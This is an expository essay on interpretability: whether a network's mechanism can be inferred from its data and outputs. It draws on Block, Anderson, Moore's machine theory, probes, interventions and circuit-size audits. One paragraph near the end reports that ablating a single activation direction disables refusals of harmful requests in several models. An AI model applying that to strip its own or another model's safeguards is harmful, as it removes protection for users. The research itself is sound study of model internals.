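# Whether the mechanisms of learned systems can be inferred from their training data and observable outputs

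## What it means to infer a mechanism

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure sets and no programmer writes by hand. The people who build a network know how they trained it and can record everything it outputs, but they may still not know its mechanism, the internal causal process that turns inputs into outputs. Researchers can look for the mechanism by studying the network's internal activity, but this takes access to those internals and a great deal of labour. It is therefore useful to know when the training data and outputs, which are easier to obtain, would be enough to infer the mechanism.

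### How training produces a network

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer gives the answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

Training needs data, some starting weights (a number called the random seed fixes the draw), an objective and a rule for updates. The objective is a quantity to raise or lower, such as prediction error. Under the usual rule, gradient descent, the computer works out how much the error $L$ would change if a weight $w$ moved slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

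$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The computer repeatedly updates every weight this way. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward that the system collects by acting. Evolutionary methods use a fitness score, and they change the system through random mutation followed by selection instead of a gradient.

Suppose a designer wants a network that sorts lists of numbers. The designer chooses the architecture (how many layers, how they connect), collects a few million shuffled lists with their sorted versions, and picks the objective, the seed and the update rule. In doing so, the designer does not decide which numbers to compare or when to swap them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that people specify how models learn and not what they learn.

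Different mechanisms can also fit the same training data. If every training list has at most ten numbers, a memorised table of answers and a procedure that works for any length can both reach zero training error. Which one the system learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### Four levels of description

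Selection sort and merge sort are two sorting programs written by hand. Selection sort scans the list for the smallest number, swaps it to the front, and repeats this on the rest. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at their fronts. Given 7 2 9 4, both return 2 4 7 9.

Selection sort and merge sort compute the same function using different algorithms. Either program could also store its numbers in binary or decimal, a difference in representation that doesn't change the order of its steps. The lowest level is the implementation, which in a network means the weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the representation, algorithm or function.

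The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar scheme for the brain, with algorithm and representation on one level. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) applies Marr's scheme to networks and asks researchers to state which level a claim belongs to. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim about the function. "It finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular, then picks the verb" is a claim about the algorithm. "These neurons encode the subject's grammatical number" is a claim about the implementation.

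Whether an investigator can infer a mechanism therefore depends on the level of description they want. A mechanism is identifiable when the evidence rules out all alternatives except those that differ only in ways the investigator has declared irrelevant. Otherwise it is underdetermined. Inferring that a system sorts by merging, for example, is far easier than inferring its weights.

### Three inferences that people run together

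Reasoning from data to mechanism starts with the shuffled lists and ends with a claim such as "it must have learned to merge". The lists alone don't justify that claim, because they rule out only the mechanisms that fit them badly. Choosing among the mechanisms that fit well requires a premise about inductive bias.

Reasoning from outputs to mechanism starts with the finished network and its answers. Well-chosen inputs can reveal facts about the algorithm. For example, a memorised table of sorted lists fails on a list of eleven numbers if it covers only shorter lists. When customer records are sorted by surname, ordinary merge sort leaves two customers named Smith in their original order, while the usual selection sort may reverse them. But investigators can test only finitely many inputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every possible input. Barez and colleagues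 warn that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

Then there is the step from "it was trained only to do X" to "it contains nothing but X". The claim that a system trained to predict text can only imitate text has this form. It confuses the standard by which training selects weights with an inventory of what the selected weights do. Training keeps whatever lowers the error. A sorting network might come to hold a running count of the numbers it has placed, though nobody asked for a count, because the count helps. It might also carry leftovers that do no work at all. (The opposite slip is just as easy: a count would help, so the network must have one.)

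### Two classic arguments about outputs

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes the extreme case of outputs that mislead, an imagined machine that holds hour-long typed conversations. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in an hour, so a large team goes through them in advance and records every string in which one party's contributions make sense. When the human types a sentence, the machine picks at random a recorded string that begins with it and types the next sentence of that string. After the human replies, it repeats the search with all three sentences. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to anything the human types.

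Block held only that at least one kind of internal processing rules out intelligence. He allowed that Martians could be intelligent even if their processing differed from ours throughout. He answered the objection that he was redefining "intelligence" with the example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones looks like a genius until somebody learns his method. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This disagreement is about what intelligence is, and it does not affect the narrower point that a search through a table and a process that works out its replies could produce the same transcript.

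The bigger problem with applying Block's argument to a real system is the size of the table. With 26 letters and a space bar, there are about $10^{143}$ possible sequences of a hundred keystrokes, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even a table that sorts lists of ten numbers between 0 and 99 needs $10^{20}$ rows, far more than a network with a million weights can store. So an observer who knows the network's size and sees it sort randomly chosen lists correctly can rule out a pure table, but this evidence doesn't rule out any compact mechanism.

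In the 1970s, psychologists debated whether a person who imagines an object holds something like a picture of it or a set of abstract statements, called propositions. The psychologist John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that a behavioural experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, and that a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

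The proof is short. Let a model encode a stimulus with a process $E$, transform the result with $T$ and turn that into a response with $D$. Let $f$ be a one-to-one map that translates the model's representations into a rival format. Now give the rival model these processes:

$E^* = f \circ E, \quad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \quad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$

When $E^*$, $T^*$ and $D^*$ run in order, each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ before it, so $D^* \circ T^* \circ E^* = D \circ T \circ E$ and the two models respond identically to every input. Anderson applied this argument to an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model rotates a grid of filled and empty cells by a small angle at a time. A propositional model holds a list of strokes, with their lengths and an angle of orientation, and changes that angle in equally small steps.

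Anderson's argument drew immediate objections, including Hayes-Roth's *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978). Critics argued that timing and other constraints can distinguish the rival models. Anderson had anticipated part of this objection. His rival model goes through steps that correspond to the original model's, so it also matches the original's reaction times, provided that it can run $T$ and both translations fast enough. He admitted that knowledge of physiology might rule out such a speed-up, but thought that nobody had that knowledge.

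The reply about timing is strong against a rival algorithm but much weaker against a rival representation. Selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons on a list of a thousand numbers, while merge sort makes at most 8,977. On eight numbers, the figures are 28 and at most 17. An observer can therefore tell the programs apart by timing them on lists of several lengths. Merge sort could imitate selection sort's timing by idling, but selection sort could imitate merge sort's only on hardware that runs faster as the list gets longer, which an observer can rule out if they know the hardware's speed is fixed. However, a merge sort in binary and a merge sort in decimal make exactly the same comparisons, and Anderson's construction likewise changes the representation while keeping the sequence of steps. For many networks, timing is even weaker evidence, because a network with a fixed number of layers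 does the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given size.

Anderson did not conclude that modelling was hopeless, since a new experiment can rule out a model that fits existing data, along with all its equivalents. But he denied that behaviour could establish whether a representation is pictorial or propositional, "barring decisive physiological data", which he thought unlikely to be obtained for brains. Researchers have much better access to the internals of artificial networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that only the computation required limits what researchers can observe and change inside one.

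### Probes and interventions

Researchers who can inspect a network's internal activity still have to infer its mechanism. They usually start with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some variable from that activity. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a network $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, $f_l(x)$ is the activity at layer $l$, and the probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a property $z$. For the sorting network, a researcher might record the activity of a middle layer on thousands of lists and train a probe to predict the median of each list.

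Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use the median. The input list determines the median, so a powerful enough probe could compute it itself from any layer that still encodes the list. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who also train the probe on a task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. They define the probe's selectivity as the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the random one. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, and more complex probes tend to have low selectivity.

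A selective probe can still mislead, because a network can encode information that doesn't affect its output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could learn to read it from the models anyway.

To find out whether a network uses something, a researcher has to change that thing, which is called an intervention, and watch the output. The sorting programs show why this is so much more informative than observing outputs alone. Halfway through sorting 7 2 9 4, merge sort has sorted the two halves and holds 2 7 4 9, while selection sort has completed two rounds and holds 2 4 9 7. The researcher stops each program there and overwrites the first two places with what the same program would hold there, at the same point, if it were sorting 8 1 6 3. Those values are 1 8 for merge sort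 and 1 3 for selection sort. When the programs finish, merge sort returns 1 4 8 9 and selection sort returns 1 3 7 9, although without the intervention they return the same output for every list of numbers.

This is an interchange intervention, which sets an internal variable to the value that it would have on a different input. Geiger and colleagues build a definition of "implements an algorithm" out of such changes. Let $L$ be the network, $H$ the algorithm, $\tau$ a translation of the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ a translation of interventions. The network implements the algorithm when

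$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$

for every intervention $i$ in the set under consideration. In words, interfering with the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as interfering with the algorithm in the corresponding way. The translation need not match single units with single variables. In one of their worked examples the algorithm has a variable for "these two inputs are equal", and in the network this corresponds to two units having equal activity. A researcher who inspected either unit alone would miss it.

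Interventions need controls as much as probes do. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that deletes a property from a model's representations and measures how far performance falls, but the deletion can also damage other things. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares an older deletion method, INLP, with two newer, more precise ones, using random deletions as a check. In two of three cases, random deletions hurt the model's main task more than INLP's targeted deletion did, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of the property. The newer methods passed the check in all three cases. Even a result that passes this check may be incomplete, because an experiment can confirm one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, as Barez and colleagues point out.

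### The recipe and the result

Some researchers doubt that the result of training is the right thing to try to understand. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued in 2019 that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that this code is much easier to understand than the trained network's millions of weights. By analogy, they conjectured that the rules by which brains develop and learn may be far easier to understand than the resulting tuning and connections, and suggested that neuroscience should study the rules.

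It is hard to dispute that the training recipe is compact, but the recipe also requires a dataset, which is far from compact. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image networks, makes this point. The review also says that shorter descriptions of the trained network itself may be possible, since only certain sets of weights work well and these may share essential properties.

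Knowing how to produce a network need not explain how it works. Someone with the script that trains the sorting network could make another one and still not know whether it sorts by merging. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes this problem for deep networks in general, where researchers know every connection, the learning rule and the network's entire history of training stimuli, but what would count as understanding the network remains an open question.

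Sometimes a trained network does have a short description. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of stereo images, which requires working out which points in the two images show the same point in the world. They traced the strength and sign of the network's connections and found that it relied mainly on negative weights, which suppress false matches, although one would naturally guess that it looks for correct ones.

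## Finite-state machines and networks that compute parity

Long before anyone trained a large neural network, computer scientists had worked out what can be inferred from the outputs of a simpler system, the finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed set of internal states, each with an assigned output. It reads one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol determine the next state. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore considered an experimenter who can feed symbols into such a machine and record its outputs but cannot open it.

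### Two machines for parity

The parity of a string of zeros and ones is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. A machine with two states, Even and Odd, can compute parity. It starts in Even, changes state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. It outputs 0 in Even and 1 in Odd.

A machine with four states can also compute parity by counting the ones modulo 4. Each 1 moves it from state 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 back to 0. It outputs 0 in states 0 and 2, and 1 in states 1 and 3. On the string 1101, the two-state machine passes through Odd, Even, Even, Odd, while the four-state machine passes through 1, 2, 2, 3. Both output 1, 0, 0, 1. They agree on every string. After $k$ ones, the two-state machine outputs $k \bmod 2$ and the four-state machine outputs $(k \bmod 4) \bmod 2$. These are equal because 4 is even.

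The machines still store different information. An engineer who reads the four-state machine's memory can tell whether it has received two ones or four, but the two-state machine does not record this. If the four-state machine stores its state as two binary digits, flipping the right-hand digit reverses every later output. A probe could also read the left-hand digit, but flipping it never changes an output.

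Outputs determine the smallest machine that can produce them, except for the names of its states. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever symbols follow them, the outputs from then on are the same. For parity, this definition, which depends only on outputs, gives two classes of strings, those with an even number of ones and those with an odd number. Any machine that computes parity needs at least one state for each class, because a machine that is in the same state after two strings must produce the same outputs from then on. The smallest machine has exactly one state per class, and any two parity machines of that size are identical except for their state names.

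Someone who has a machine's full diagram can reduce it to this smallest equivalent. They first group the states by output, then split any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, and repeat until no group splits. In the four-state machine, grouping by output puts state 0 with state 2 and state 1 with state 3. Neither group splits, so each becomes a single state, which gives the two-state machine.

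The original machine can't be recovered from the reduced one, because machines that count modulo 6, 8 or any other even number all reduce to the same two states. An observer who knows every output therefore can't tell which one is running. The rival representations in Anderson's argument about mental images held the same information in different formats, whereas these machines differ in how much information they store.

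### How many tests it takes

So far the observer has had unlimited tests. Suppose instead that the observer has tried only strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and the outputs have always matched parity. A machine with about two thousand states could pass all the same tests by tracking parity, but also count the symbols and give wrong answers from the 1,001st onwards. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in some further test.

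The difficulty disappears if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with at most $n$ states each disagree on any string, they disagree on one of at most $2n-2$ symbols. This follows from running the splitting procedure on the states of both machines together. Grouping by output gives at least two groups. Each further round looks one symbol further ahead and either creates a new group or ends the procedure. There are at most $2n$ groups, so at most $2n-2$ rounds can create one. An experimenter who knows that a machine has at most four states can therefore run it on all 64 binary strings of length six, restarting it each time, and determine its smallest equivalent with certainty.

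For neural networks, the limits are usually too large to help. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries its internal activity from each step to the next, much like a finite-state machine. A network with only six internal units, each stored in 32 bits, could have up to $2^{192}$ states.

What an experimenter can infer also depends on whether they can restart the machine. Take a machine with states A, B, C and D that outputs 1 in D and 0 elsewhere. The symbol 0 takes A and C to D, and B to A. The symbol 1 takes A and B to C, and C to D. For each pair of states, some test distinguishes them. But if the machine starts in A and the experimenter has only one copy and cannot restart it, they can never establish that it started in A. An initial 0 leads to D from both A and C, and an initial 1 leads to C from both A and B. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this theorem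 of Moore's to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This limit matters less for trained networks, since researchers can usually rerun them from the same starting point.

Trying every string up to some length is also slow. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987), Dana Angluin introduced a much faster method, L\*, which needs two kinds of query. A membership query returns the machine's answer on a string the investigator chooses. An equivalence query tests a guess at the whole machine and returns either confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the guess fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest equivalent machine and the length of the counterexamples.

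On parity, L\* takes five membership queries and one equivalence query. The empty string, 0 and 1 give the answers 0, 0 and 1. Since 1 gives a different answer from the empty string, it must lead to a new state. The strings 10 and 11 give 1 and 0, which match the states already found, so the investigator submits the two-state machine. If the target instead outputs 1 only when the number of ones is a multiple of four, the first guess is wrong, and a counterexample such as 1111 leads to further queries that uncover all four states. But if the hidden machine is the modulo-4 counter for parity, every reply is the same as for the two-state machine, so the investigator finds only two states. As Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, inference algorithms typically rely on a correspondence between states and classes of equivalent strings, and the extra states of the modulo-4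 counter have no classes of their own.

L\* is hard to use on a trained network because it relies on equivalence queries. Running the network answers a membership query, but nobody can confirm a guess about the whole system. By Moore's theorem, membership queries alone can never be enough. Investigators can test the guess on a large random sample, but this may miss rare exceptions.

### Transformers that skip the steps

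Even the smallest equivalent machine may poorly describe how a network computes its output, because the network need not go through states one at a time. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes all positions of a sequence together through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. A six-layer transformer therefore cannot carry out a hundred of the machine's steps by using one layer for each.

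In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can reproduce any finite-state machine with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The layers combine the effects of symbols instead of following the state from one symbol to the next. In the two-state parity machine, 0 means "stay" and 1 means "switch". For 1101, one layer can reduce 11 to "stay" and 01 to "switch", and the next combines these into "switch", so a machine that starts in Even ends in Odd. Each layer doubles the number of symbols covered, so seven layers are enough for a hundred symbols. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the sequence length.

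For many machines, a network with a fixed number of layers can simulate the machine on inputs of any length. The proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks a machine down into counters and memory units, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has a related proof that blocks of layers can be stacked, one per component machine, with a lookup table feeding earlier components' results into the next. The exceptions include machines that track every rearrangement of five objects. For these, no fixed number of layers is enough at reasonable width and precision unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

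A transformer can compute parity with just one layer. Attention adds up the ones, and the feed-forward network determines whether the total is odd. Neither of the parity machines above computes this total.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences. Memorisation can't explain this, since the networks were trained on at most a million sequences and there are $2^{100}$ binary sequences of that length. But accuracy on parity fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones or used sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network kept perfect accuracy on both tests, as did a transformer trained to write out intermediate states.

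A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the count is odd would be expected to fail in this way, because few of its training examples have unusual counts. But other mechanisms might fail on the same inputs. Liu and colleagues did not claim that their networks had learned the constructions in the proofs. They looked at some attention patterns, which matched one construction, and reported that they could interpret only a few simple models.

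### Two algorithms from the same data

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined model internals more thoroughly. They trained transformers to track the order of three or five objects through a sequence of 100 rearrangements. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps for a given rearrangement is either always odd or always even, so rearrangements have a parity too.

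Some of the trained models showed signs of an associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements into ever longer stretches, as in the logarithmic shortcut. The rest showed signs of a parity-associative algorithm, which first determines whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. That rules out half of the possible final orders, and the model then finds the right one among those left by combining rearrangements in a similar way. The researchers knew of no earlier proposal of this algorithm for the task. They found no evidence that any model went through the rearrangements one by one.

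Li and colleagues told the groups apart with probes and interventions. A linear probe could read the parity of the final order from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative models. They also ran each model on two sequences that differed in the first rearrangement and copied internal activity from one run into the other. The amount they had to copy at each layer to restore the original answer differed between the groups, as expected from the two algorithms. Both methods classified each model the same way. However, they point out that these signatures are necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms, so the real mechanisms may be more complicated.

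Changing only the order of the training examples could change which algorithm a model learned. Someone who has the whole dataset, the architecture and the starting weights may therefore be unable to say which algorithm will result without rerunning the training. Some choices did make the result predictable. Pretrained models from the Pythia family tended to learn the associative algorithm, while models of the same design with random starting weights tended to learn the parity-associative one. The pretrained models consistently switched to the parity-associative algorithm when the researchers first trained them to predict parity alone. Networks trained on modular addition also split between two proposed algorithms, called the Clock and the Pizza.

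At the lengths used in training, both groups gave correct answers. On longer sequences, the associative models generally did better, and they began to get the parity wrong at the same length as the order. The parity-associative models continued to get the parity right after they had started to get the order wrong. In later experiments, Li and colleagues used this difference to sort models by their outputs alone after 10,000 training steps. Outputs were enough to distinguish the two algorithms, but only because work on the models' internals had already identified those two as the candidates.

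### What it costs to establish a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general answer to how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. The paper is a preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs or repeat its experiments.

Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism. An experimenter can choose among several actions, such as setting the input or overwriting a unit, and each action $a$ produces outcomes with probabilities $P^a_\theta$. The claim to establish has the form $F(\theta) > c$, where $F$ is some measurable property of the mechanism. Let $\mathcal{H}_c$ be the set of mechanisms for which the claim is false. The information distance is

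$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in \overline{\mathcal{H}_c}} \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one trial gives against $\theta'$ when $\theta$ is true. Each weight $w_a$ is the share of trials that use action $a$, and the bar over $\mathcal{H}_c$ means that the set includes the mechanisms on its boundary. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the actions to maximize that evidence.

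Suppose an experimenter wants a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$. If $D^* = 0$, the rule will assert the claim with probability at most $\alpha$ even when the claim is true, however many trials there are. If $D^* > 0$, a rule that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs on average at least

$\log(1/\alpha) / D^*(\theta)$

trials. The paper also constructs a procedure whose cost approaches this bound as $\alpha$ shrinks, without any advance knowledge of the mechanism.

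For example, suppose the claim is that overwriting a certain set of units has the predicted effect more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. Then $D^*$ is about 0.0102, and with $\alpha = 0.05$ the bound is 293 trials. A practical procedure in the paper took a median of 1,280 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the bound rises to 5,230 trials, because it grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and 90%.

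### Twins that differ inside

To show that $D^*$ can be exactly zero, He, Wu and colleagues built two systems of four noisy units each. In the recurrent system, each unit computes the parity of the other three and is correct with probability 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. The feed-forward system is a chain in which the first unit is a fair coin and each later unit copies the one before it with reliability 0.697. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent system or the third unit of the chain.

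In both systems the output equals the input with probability 0.5776. This is easy to calculate if a unit's two values are $+1$ and $-1$, because parity is then a product. After two steps in the recurrent system, the product contains the first unit's starting value three times and every other unit's starting value twice, so all but the first cancel out. What remains is the input times noise with mean $0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 = 0.155$, and the two links of the chain give noise with the same mean.

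The systems nevertheless differ in integrated information, which one theory identifies with consciousness. It measures roughly how much a system's influence on its own past and next states depends on its parts being connected. Its value is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain. The input-output trials have the same probabilities in both systems, so they can never establish that the recurrent system's value is above zero.

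Recording one internal unit distinguishes the two systems, giving expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four trials. These figures assume that the sensor errs 10% of the time and that the experimenter already has full descriptions of both systems. Choosing between two known systems is much easier than working out an unknown mechanism.

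The twins are mathematically proven to behave identically, but only at one delay. Their corresponding outputs differ if the experimenter reads them after one step or three, so purely external tests at those delays would distinguish the two systems. The paper proves that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay, but the construction adds a copy of all the units for each step, so the twin gets larger as the delay gets longer.

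Recording a system's internal units doesn't always identify its mechanism either, if some units stay hidden. When the experimenter cannot record one unit of a four-unit parity network, mechanisms whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical one-step recordings. In larger parity networks with several hidden units, recordings of any length reveal only the product of those units' reliabilities (each rescaled so that zero means random output), but a single intervention on a hidden unit reveals more.

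### Equal accuracy and unequal circuits

He, Wu and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to output the running parity of six-digit binary strings. All 30 are correct on each of the 64 possible strings, so no test of accuracy on the task can distinguish them.

The researchers measured the circuit's size with interchange interventions. After a network had read three digits, they replaced the values of some of its hidden units with the values those units took after reading three different digits, and then fed in three more digits. The intervention succeeds if the final answer is what it would have been had the network read the different digits first. The circuit size is the smallest number of units whose replacement succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in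 one.

The success rates are exact, because the researchers computed them for every set of units and all 512 combinations of digits. The circuit sizes depend on the threshold, and they describe an aspect of implementation, namely where the network keeps its information. All 30 networks might run the same two-state parity machine and spread its one bit of memory over different numbers of units. The networks are equally accurate, but their answer probabilities might still differ in some way that tracks circuit size.

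The researchers repeated the measurement on language models. They compared GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 144 attention heads, with five models that have the same architecture. These five were trained the same way as one another but with different random seeds. Each model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The researchers replaced the output of some heads with the output those heads produce on a sentence where the other name is correct.

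| Model | Task accuracy | Success rate of best two heads | Success rate of best three heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

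At a threshold of 90%, all five seed models need two heads, and they differ only when the threshold rises to 95%. The sizes at 90% are exact over all heads for a sample of 2,048 sentence pairs, while those at 95% cover only the 14 most influential heads of each model. In every seed model, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. This much agreement between independent training runs makes these models weaker evidence for hidden differences than the parity networks. GPT-2 small differs clearly, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time, but it was also trained with a different recipe.

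The threshold affects how many interventions are needed to establish a claim, as well as whether the claim is true. The procedure needed a median of 93,916 interventions to establish that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small, where the best three succeed 90.5% of the time. It needed 391 to establish that two heads are enough in the model with seed 81, where the success rate is 97.5%. Researchers more commonly estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and infer the circuit size from the estimates. With 100 prompts, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16% of the time.

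### Audits of larger models

Nobody can compute the exact answers for larger models, so He, Wu and colleagues used their method to make predictions that they could then test. They studied seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each, including naming a country's capital. For each task, they searched for promising sets of heads and estimated success rates in a pilot. They then registered claims such as "at most three heads suffice at a threshold of 90%", together with the expected number of interventions, before collecting the data to test those claims.

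The procedure certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. For 89% of these, the number of interventions fell within a range that they had expected to contain it 80% of the time. The results rest on samples, and the 5% limit on error applies to each claim separately, so it does not guarantee that all 220 are true. But every certified set also cleared its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

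Showing that no smaller set would do takes much more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Doing this for all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Finding a set that works and ruling out every smaller one establishes the exact circuit size at the chosen threshold. For instance, three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three.

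The same method worked on refusals. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, 120 to 200 trials were enough to certify that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity prevents refusal for more than 90% of such requests. The models refused between 65% and 91% of 572 harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% afterwards. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

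## What a known function reveals about a network's weights

All 30 parity networks gave the right answer for every string, but each answer is a single digit, and the numerical outputs behind it may have differed between networks. An observer who knew a network's exact numerical output for every possible input could learn nothing more from experiments on inputs and outputs. How much this knowledge would reveal about the weights depends largely on the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs.

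### Linear networks

In a linear network, each unit passes on its sum unchanged. With one hidden layer, the network multiplies the input $x$ by a grid of weights, the matrix $W_1$, to get the activity of the hidden units. It then multiplies this activity by a second matrix, $W_2$, to get the output, so the function is $W_2W_1x$. Now take any invertible matrix $G$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $G^{-1}$, can undo. Then

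$W_2W_1 = (W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)$

A network with the weights $GW_1$ and $W_2G^{-1}$ therefore computes the same function, although $G$ transforms its hidden activity. Anderson's argument about mental images has the same structure, with $G$ translating between formats.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that returns its input unchanged. These weights work for any number $k$:

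$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -k \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$

The input (1, 0) produces the hidden activity (1, 0), and the input (0, 1) produces $(k, 1)$. Researchers often compare two patterns of activity by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the patterns point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if opposite.

| $k$ | Hidden activity for (1, 0) | Hidden activity for (0, 1) | Cosine similarity | Outputs |
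|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 0.95 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| −3 | (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | −0.95 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

Other values of $k$ give every similarity strictly between −1 and 1. Someone who examined the hidden layers might conclude that one network represents the two inputs as nearly identical and another represents them as nearly opposite, even though the networks produce the same output for every input.

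### When the training data fix the hidden layer

The function does not determine $k$, so whatever does must come from how training arrives at one solution rather than another. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible squared error on its training data, assuming the hidden layer is wide enough. They divided these solutions into four overlapping classes according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

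| Class | What the weights minimise, besides the training error | Do the training data fix the hidden similarities? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the product $W_2W_1$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activity plus size of $W_2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Yes |

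All networks in the least-squares class compute the same function, on new inputs as well as on the training data, but their hidden layers can look like almost anything. In one task, a network learns where each of several items belongs in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solve the task perfectly and make the hidden activity for the items form a picture of an elephant.

In the minimum representation-norm solutions to the same task, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden activity. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the similarities also reflect the statistics of the inputs. The training data therefore determine the hidden similarities in both classes of solution, but usually in different ways.

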